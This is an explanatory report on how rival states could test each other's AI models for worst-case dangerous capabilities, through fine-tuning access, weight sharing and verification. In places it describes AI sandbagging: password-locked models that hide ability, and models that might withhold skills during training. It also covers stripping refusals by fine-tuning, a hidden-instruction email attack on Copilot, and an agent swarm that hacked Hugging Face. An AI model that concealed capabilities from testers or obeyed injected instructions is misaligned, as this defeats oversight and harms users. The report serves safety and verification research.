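# Weight Access and Secret Elicitation Methods in AI Capability Testing Between Rival States

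## What is worst-case testing, and why would rival states want it?

Worst-case testing of an AI system estimates the most that a capable and determined user could get it to do. An ordinary test measures what the system does when somebody asks in the usual way. The difference matters for any agreement between governments that forbids AI systems with certain dangerous abilities, because a government trying to break the agreement would be a very capable and determined user.

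Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree only that neither will deploy an AI model able to break into an electricity grid's control network and shut the grid down unaided, meaning with no human hacker choosing the steps. Each has to satisfy the other that its model cannot do this. A has little reason to trust B's assurances and cannot see the model, which runs on B's computers, so A asks to test it. In that test, A is the testing state and B, whose model is being tested, is the host state. The roles reverse when A's model is tested.

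Although the rule is made up, the worry behind it is real. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that concern rose at high levels in the United States and China after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. In July, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) connects that hack with growing calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards.

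### From default behaviour to the worst case

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on chosen data or tasks. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, and an attacker might fine-tune the same model on thousands of worked examples of network intrusion.

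Elicitation means getting a model to show as much of a capability as it can. The simplest method is prompting, such as rewording a request or adding an example of a good answer. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line and somewhere to keep notes, or use more computation by letting it try a task many times. In the strongest tests, they usually fine-tune the model as well.

Suppose that A's testers begin by asking B's model to attack a replica of a grid operator's network. It refuses in 100 tries out of 100. This default behaviour shows that B's developers taught the model to refuse, but not whether it could carry out the attack. The testers then ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. This version tries and fails every time, mostly because it loses track of what it has already done. Given a command line and a notebook, it succeeds 4 times in 100.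 After fine-tuning on intrusion exercises, it succeeds 35 times. A tester who stopped at the first step would have reported that the model was harmless. These figures are invented, and real gains from fine-tuning vary a good deal.

The worst case is the highest success rate that a determined user could draw out of the model with any elicitation effort within their means. A test tries only a few of those efforts, so its result is a lower bound on the model's true capability, leaving aside luck in a small number of trials. The elicitation gap is the difference between the success rate the test drew out and the rate better methods would have drawn out. Testers cannot measure this gap directly, because they would need those better methods to do so.

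Success is therefore much stronger evidence than failure. If the model shuts down the replica grid once without help, A knows that it can, but a thousand failures show only that these testers, with these methods, could not make it succeed. The agreement between A and B depends on a finding of failure, and so on how hard the testers tried. Under-elicitation, which is testing with less skill or effort than was available, makes a model look weaker than it is. It can result from haste or a small budget, or it can be deliberate if the people running the test want the model to pass.

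Even if the agreement forbids only deployment, A needs to test more than the deployed model's default behaviour, because B's government has access to the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away once the inspectors leave. A test of default behaviour would therefore reassure A only if B already intended to comply. Such a test is reasonable for a regulator worried about misuse by ordinary customers, since they use the model with its refusals in place.

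How far testers can go depends on their access to the model, which comes in three broad grades:

| Access | What testers can do | What this allows in the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the replies | Prompting, tools, many attempts |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internals | The same, with some evidence of why an attempt failed |
| White-box | See all the internals and fine-tune the model | The full range of elicitation, including training for intrusion |

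The host can supply a helpful-only model for black-box queries, which removes the problem of refusals without revealing the weights. But a tester who wants to choose how the model is changed, and to check that the change was made, needs white-box access or something close to it.

### Two secrets, held by different parties

In the simplest form of white-box access, the host state (B) gives the testing state (A) a copy of its model's weights, which B could never take back. A could run the model, study it and train it further for its own purposes, including the attack that the agreement forbids. B therefore has a strong reason to offer only black-box access, the form with which A would find the least.

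The testing state, A, guards its methods. To fine-tune B's model for intrusion, A needs practice tasks, a way to score attempts, suitable tools, and knowledge of how to improve this kind of model. All of these would work equally well on B's next model, so B's engineers could learn from any test they can watch, and they would learn more from more skilled testers. A may therefore use its second-best methods, in which case a pass means less.

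Because the two secrets belong to different parties, protecting one tends to expose the other. If B sends its weights to A's laboratory, A's methods stay private, but B has given away its model. If A's testers work on B's machines, B's weights stay private, but B can record everything the testers do. As a compromise, A could send training data and let B do the fine-tuning. This still exposes A's methods, because B holds the data, and A also has to trust that B did the training properly.

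States have some reason to fear that a rival's testers would also act as spies, since even talks can reveal a country's weaknesses. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, defended AI talks with China partly because they help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Testers working on a rival's best model would see far more than the diplomats Chu was describing.

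### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, so they are the pair most likely to need these tests. Their governments discussed AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. At the time, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Those actors are a common adversary, and the two governments can work against them without inspecting each other.

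Accounts differ on how firm the May agreement was. Chow reports that the two countries agreed to a new round of intergovernmental talks, with few details. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no similar statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was published. Lim and Kok write that the idea was discussed in May but not formalised.

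The September agreement is better documented. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. At its end, the White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and China's State Council published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

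The passages nearly match, and both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the State Council refers to AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Neither passage mentions testing, verification or any limit on what either country may build.

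An incident channel is a modest request to make of rivals, since each government decides what it reports. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need strategic trust first and only have to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. A capability test would require each government to let the other examine something it considers a strategic asset, and relations in September were hardly ready for that. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China called the accusation groundless. If Washington objects to what Chinese firms learn from a model's answers, even black-box testing by a Chinese team would be sensitive.

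In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This seems to be the closest that either government has come in public to joint testing, but it still falls short, because each side would describe how it tests its own models without examining the other's. Secrecy would also limit the exchange, since each government would be least willing to describe the practices most worth hearing about.

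It is also unclear whether Beijing had agreed to that agenda. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing among the subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out a week later. The article cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

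Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention testing. The following day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). When Udinmwen wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) on 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work.

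It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. The governments had announced no date for one by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards describes one. None of these official statements mentions joint testing of models, either as a proposal or as an agreement. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again.

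Both governments have reasons to go slowly. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A test that might disqualify a country's best model raises both concerns.

### Verification as a shared research subject

People outside government have asked for more. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, proposed that the two countries share ways to test for dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens. It suggested doing this through the official dialogue, with unofficial meetings for the less sensitive parts. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

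Chinese and Western researchers now also write together about verification, meaning the ways one state can check that another keeps its commitments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Two others, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had already worked on a broader paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025).

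Shih and colleagues examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that somebody can check. To turn the grid agreement's goal of "no dangerous cyber models" into such a claim, A and B would have to agree on which attack they mean, on what kind of network, with which tools and after how much fine-tuning.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the grid case, oversight would most naturally mean inspectors or auditors who examine how B tests its model. Proof would mean technical evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result. Infrastructure would mean checks built into the chips and data centres on which the model runs. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements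 both countries could accept will take further research and testing, and involvement from public authorities and industry.

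## How much does fine-tuning add to what a test finds?

Suppose that A and B write 1,000 intrusion exercises, each a small network to break into, and their rule forbids any model that can solve more than 60% of them. Suppose also that A's testers get B's model to solve 35% by prompting alone, 48% after giving it a command line and somewhere to keep notes, and 66% after fine-tuning it. The model passes if B allows only black-box access, because the testers get no further than 48%, but it fails if B lets them fine-tune it.

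The reason is a simple inequality. Write s(e) for the share of exercises that the model solves under method e, where a method is a complete recipe, such as "fine-tune on these 500 examples, then allow ten attempts". Let E be the set of methods that the testers try, and U the set that a determined user could try. The test gives the best score over E, but the agreement concerns the best score over U. If the user could do everything the testers did, E lies inside U, and therefore:

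best s(e) over E ≤ best s(e) over U

Trying another method can raise the testers' best score but can't lower it. If that score is above 60%, they therefore know that the model's full capability is too. If it is below 60%, they can conclude that the full capability is also below 60% only if the elicitation gap (full capability minus best score) is smaller than the distance from their best score to 60%, and they don't know the gap.

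A could try to make up for weak access with a stricter threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks, suggests conservative thresholds for much the same reason. If A knew that fine-tuning would add 18 points, it could set the threshold for black-box tests at 42%, and B's model would fail with its score of 48%. But if the gain could be anything from 0 to 30 points, A would have to set the threshold at 30% to be safe. That would rule out a model that scores 31%, even if fine-tuning could not improve it. B would be unlikely to accept this, so both the size of the gain and how much it varies between models matter.

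Chance complicates the inequality a little. With 1,000 exercises, it typically moves a score near 60% by about 1.5 points, so testers who try many methods and report the highest score will partly be picking the luckiest one. They can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of exercises and taking the score from another. Deciding where U ends is harder, because a government can afford methods that a criminal gang can't, so A and B would have to agree on whose budget to assume.

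### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI measured the gain from fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI could not stop people from training away the models' refusals after release, so it tried to find the worst case first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

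Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. They used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and published only high-level details of the training.

The first step was anti-refusal training, an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

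For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using public and internal biology questions and the browsing data behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

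For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system or a piece of code to find a hidden string. The model worked in a terminal with hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that carried solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training for use in the final test, and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training.

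| Test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |
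| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error |
| Five simulated networks to attack from start to finish | None | 0% without hints |

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the level it calls "High" capability. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and trailed it on the other three. On four further biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. On the professional hacking challenges it finished three points behind o3, according to the model card that OpenAI published with the release. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not reach "High" even if someone made a determined effort to get it there, and released it. OpenAI also wrote in the model card that the hacking scores were probably lower bounds, because better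 elicitation could raise them substantially.

The study also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals from China: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though on most tests at least one rival already scored at or near the level of the released version. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals, and they acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the rivals' worst case. For OpenAI's decision, the error was a cautious one, because releasing gpt-oss would have mattered less if the rivals were stronger. But a comparison between A and B would be misleading if A's experts fine-tuned B's model while B's experts only prompted A's, because the difference in scores would partly reflect the difference in testing methods.

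### Why biology improved and hacking did not

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser. Neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. When the model failed, it was usually because it misjudged time limits, misread the output of its tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, and practice at hacking improved them little.

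Several other methods also added little, none of them more than four percentage points. In consensus voting, many copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer wins. It did not raise the score on the multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge, the only biology test on which the researchers report trying it. For hacking, they tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. They used successful attempts by a precursor of o3 as the examples and saw no improvement. They also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best, which helped slightly.

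Letting the model retry each challenge did help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to a curve in which the share of challenges solved within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If α is 1, each retry is independent of earlier attempts, and if it is smaller, retries tend to fail in the same way. The fitted curve implies that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker who made hundreds of attempts on a live network would risk being noticed, but a government with its own replica of a grid could rehearse as often as it liked.

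The biology result is fairly encouraging for A. B could supply a helpful-only model with a browser and keep its weights, and A would probably see much of the gain that OpenAI saw. Without a helpful-only model, refusals can hide much of what a model knows. In more recent biology tests, SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. On the questions they did answer, they outscored a pre-release model SecureBio was evaluating. The comparison is rough because those may have been the easier questions, but counting each refusal as a failure would have understated what the two models knew.

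The hacking result is harder to apply to other models, and A and B could not assume that fine-tuning would add as little to a model built in 2026. The result describes a model from the middle of 2025, and hacking scores rose quickly afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance* gives 76% for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That 49-point difference between models is far larger than the gain from fine-tuning a single model, which was too small to distinguish from noise. If general clumsiness held gpt-oss back, a more competent model might also gain much more from the same fine-tuning.

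### Models with a known ceiling

Nobody knows the full capability of gpt-oss, so nobody can work out how much of it OpenAI's attempt missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by building models whose full capability they knew. They trained capable models to answer at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password, and compared the results with the models' scores when given the password.

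The main experiments covered 3,837 coding problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what was wrong with code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For coding, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, a far weaker model. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen roughly Pythia's ability.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations undid the lock with little data. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics also restored the model's ability in the others, and some recovery carried over between subjects even when each had its own password.

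Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but did not reach their own full performance, however many demonstrations they were trained on. In the code-explanation task, even good demonstrations did not bring the model to full performance, probably because it could not imitate them well.

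The researchers also tried reinforcement learning for cases where testers have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code explanation, provided the model's starting behaviour was good enough. In mathematics, the model imitating Pythia seldom reached a correct answer, so the training had little to reward.

These locks were simple, and the researchers did not try to make them resist fine-tuning. When they locked very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. More importantly, the right prompt would have revealed a password-locked ability, so the experiment could measure only how well fine-tuning uncovers a skill the model already has, not how well it adds a new one.

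The gpt-oss study later tested both, with less encouraging results for new skills. Supervised imitation, which had unlocked coding with a single example, did not improve gpt-oss's hacking. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning can uncover existing skills easily and reliably but is much worse at creating new ones. Fine-tuning access is therefore a strong safeguard for A against a model that holds back under ordinary prompting, but a weaker guide to what B could build with a large training programme.

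### What fine-tuning can miss

The results of fine-tuning depend on the training examples, and a government may have better examples than its inspectors. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state could hold a private database of software vulnerabilities that testers have never seen. OpenAI's own training set covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), while B's hackers might have a collection of them.

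Some abilities depend on knowledge that a model never acquired. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's maximum performance more than reinforcement learning did, but they have some evidence that the effect would be modest. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data was not reduced in this way, performed about as well as gpt-oss after the same anti-refusal training.

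Scores can also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that keeps its notes, divides a large job into parts and hands them to other copies of the model. OpenAI's was basic, and Wallace and colleagues list more elaborate scaffolds among the things that might have raised their scores. To illustrate how much the choice of scaffold can matter, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected published results on a software engineering benchmark in *Frontier Lag*. In one comparison, the weaker scaffold achieved only 53% of the stronger one's score, though it also ran an older model, which accounts for some of the difference.

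Shortfalls of this kind can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if a test falls short in nine respects and keeps 90% of the model's performance in each, only 39% remains. This assumes that the nine are independent, but in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, so the real loss may be smaller.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions, and that automated graders were unreliable at judging those answers. The paper studied safe behaviour rather than hidden ability, but a careless tester runs a similar risk. If A's training damaged B's model, a low score afterwards would not show that the model had lacked the ability beforehand. A would need to check that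 the model had kept its general abilities, as OpenAI did after its anti-refusal training.

Finally, a model might itself withhold an ability during training, so that even competent fine-tuning failed to bring it out.

Testers can fall short in many ways, so they need a rule for when to stop. Goemans and colleagues propose that they keep revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they would stop only when no known approach promised a large improvement. But testers can apply this rule only to methods they know about, and developers have reasons not to disclose their best ones. A's testers could follow the rule and still be a year behind B's engineers.

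### Three ways to fine-tune a rival's model

"Fine-tuning access" can mean three different arrangements. A could hold a copy of B's weights and train it on A's own computers. B could keep the weights on its machines and offer an interface, as some AI companies do for their customers, through which A would upload data, choose the settings and query the changed model. Or B could carry out the training A requested, and A would look at the results.

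The third arrangement has been tried, though between friendly parties. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method for gpt-oss. One of them was METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR saw a draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini. METR (2025) reports that it then made 17 recommendations and that OpenAI did all the training itself. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations.

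The advice improved the test. OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors after METR asked for training data closer to the protocol exam, and it reported more fully on how far refusals explained the model's failures. But OpenAI set the terms. It would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and a nondisclosure agreement gave it approval over METR's published review. When METR asked what score would count as "High" capability, OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. If B ran A's training on these terms, A would have to trust that B had worked hard at it, even though B would have a strong incentive not to.

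How much this matters depends on the kind of test:

| What A wants to do | Least access that would do | What A takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | Ask B to do it | Little about the refusals, since A can count them itself |
| Train on worked examples | An interface | That B used the examples and settings A sent |
| Train by reinforcement learning on A's own exercises | An interface that can run the exercises and score the attempts | The same, and that B supplied the agreed computing power |
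| Restore missing knowledge with a large body of documents | An interface with far more computing power, or a copy | With a copy, nothing about the training |
| Rebuild the model or combine it with another | A copy, or an interface almost as open | With a copy, nothing about the changes |

A sufficiently flexible interface could have supported every method in the gpt-oss study without the weights leaving OpenAI. The password-locked models would have needed only a simpler one, since a few hundred examples or fewer were usually enough. But an interface that accepts only worked examples would be too narrow, because it would exclude reinforcement learning, the main method OpenAI used.

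The case for giving A a copy therefore depends more on verification and secrecy than on what the test can find. A would know that the training it ordered had taken place, and B would not see the data. A would still need separate proof that the weights it received belonged to the model B actually uses, and B would still object that it could never take the copy back.

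## What could a rival gain from access to the weights?

A model's weights are a file, so A could never prove to B that it had deleted every copy. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite the leak as an example of accidental exposure. B would run the same risk if it gave its weights to A, which it trusts far less than Meta trusted those researchers.

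Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts on what AI companies risk when they let outsiders evaluate models whose weights are secret. They sort the risks into seven categories, with weaponisation as a possible result, and rate each one for several types of access. Three of those types matter most here:

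| Risk | Meaning | Queries | Reading the internals | Fine-tuning and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Getting a working copy, or training a replica on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about how the model was made to build a similar one | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor | – | – | High |
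| Safety bypass | Getting round refusals and other safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Leaking secrets by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Stealing a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access that outlasts the test | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation | Using the model to do harm | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without that type of access, and "medium" means the access helps. The ratings therefore don't measure damage. For example, queries rate "high" for bypassing safety measures and reading the internals rates "high" for theft, but B would mind the theft far more. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative.

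### Safeguards, design and weaknesses

Once A had a copy of B's model, it could train away the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a serious risk for a company that serves the public, but it matters less between A and B because A can already train its own models without refusals. B would lose a lot only if its model could do things that A's models couldn't, or if an altered copy reached criminals. If A instead changed a separate copy on B's machines, B could delete that copy after the test.

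The internals would also show A's engineers how B designed the model, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, but much less about how B trained it. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data "high" for capability reconstruction, above access to the internals, because rebuilding a model depends more on its data and training methods. When testing the model, A might also want to know what B left out of the training data, because otherwise A could mistake missing knowledge, like the gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, for a lasting limit.

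A copy would also let A look for weaknesses to exploit later. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Suppose B's ministries use the tested model to handle their email. If A had only query access, it would have to test hostile emails where B could record them. A copy would let it test millions in private and use the model's internals to find the ones most likely to work. B could retrain the model afterwards, but it wouldn't know which weaknesses A had found.

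### The dispute over a model's answers

A doesn't need the weights to benefit from B's model, because it can train its own model on the answers. The US government treats this practice, called distillation, as a serious loss. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of it.

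The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these firms have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models in millions of exchanges. The firms allegedly used proxies to bypass regional restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and saved much time and money on development. Similar complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security.

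China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson defends distillation as a common, neutral technique, says some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. In the ministry's longer Chinese-language statement, the spokesperson also objects to the broad regional restrictions in some American companies' user agreements.

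Some details of the American case are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, among Moonshot's sources. Still, the two governments disagree mainly about what happened and whether it was legitimate, and both accept that one model's answers can improve another.

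A test could add to what A can already learn from B's model. If A gave the model 1,000 intrusion exercises and allowed ten attempts at each, with 50,000 tokens per attempt, it would collect 500 million tokens. That is less than the agencies allege, but all of it would concern hacking. The data might still be of limited use, since gpt-oss gained nothing from imitating a stronger model's attacks. White House adviser Michael Kratsios also doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a test that removed refusals would give A the answers B would least want to share, which ordinary customers can't get.

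### When the tester is a state

Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators and law enforcement. Many of the protections they recommend are contractual, such as promises to destroy data or not to use it for distillation. A company can sue an evaluator that breaks such a promise, but B has no court where it could usefully sue A.

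A state can also make more use of what it finds. A small evaluator that stole a leading model might struggle to run it, but A has data centres, engineers and intelligence agencies. Hurel and colleagues count state-sponsored groups among the main threats in every category that involves deliberate harm. In a test between rivals, the state behind such groups would choose the testers, so security checks on them would do very little to protect B.

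B has one protection that a company lacks, because it will be testing A's model too. If A's testers keep using their logins after a test ends, B can suspend A's access or retaliate when its own turn comes. This works for small abuses that B can detect, but it works badly for a stolen copy, because A already has what it wanted by the time B retaliates.

### Why arms control is rare

Other weapons raise a similar problem. States could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their arms, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain this, since a state could let inspectors look everywhere. But the inspectors would also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

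Inspections under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a formal model. Suppose B considers arming in secret for one period. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds, G its gain from success, k the cost of trying, and t the chance that A detects an attempt that fails. Let S be the most that the agreement can be worth to B, which B loses if A ends it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, B will comply if

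[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is B's expected loss. A ends the agreement if B succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if B fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain. With G = 40, S = 10 and k = 1, A needs a 22% chance of detection if λ is 0.1, but about 63% if λ is 0.2. A state that can break the rules quickly must be watched much more closely. This is a problem for the grid agreement, because B could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one far faster than it could build a warship.

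Greater openness raises t, but also A's payoff from conflict. Above some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned. If deterring B takes more openness than that, no agreement based on inspections will work. If spies and satellites can detect enough on their own, the two states don't need inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in full view. They reached no agreement on land or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him and concealed the programmes. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier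 inspection teams.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The two sides settled for narrower inspections. A sensor helped by showing whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

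### Does the argument apply to weights?

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to produce and similar to permitted goods, and when other secrets sit beside it. Weights closely match this description. They fit on a few storage drives, and the same weights that let a model break into a network also let it write software and analyse intelligence. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, a tester who receives the weights acquires the weapon itself.

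Weights are in one respect a harder case than Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for, because they count what A learns only as an advantage in a war or an arms race. A could comply fully with the grid agreement and still harm B by using B's weights to improve its own commercial models.

A copy would also give A only limited assurance, because A could learn a great deal about the model it received but nothing about a second model that B hadn't declared. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors can check declared objects and sites fairly easily, but struggle to show that undeclared ones don't exist. Handing over the weights would expose almost everything of value in one model without showing whether B had others.

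Harack and colleagues note, however, that the conflict disappears if a check reveals nothing beyond compliance, or if spies already know whatever else it would reveal. If B sells its model worldwide, A can already query it as a customer, so black-box tests of the version on sale reveal little new. Tests of a helpful-only or unreleased version could reveal more. If the developer has already published a model's weights, giving A access to them exposes nothing new.

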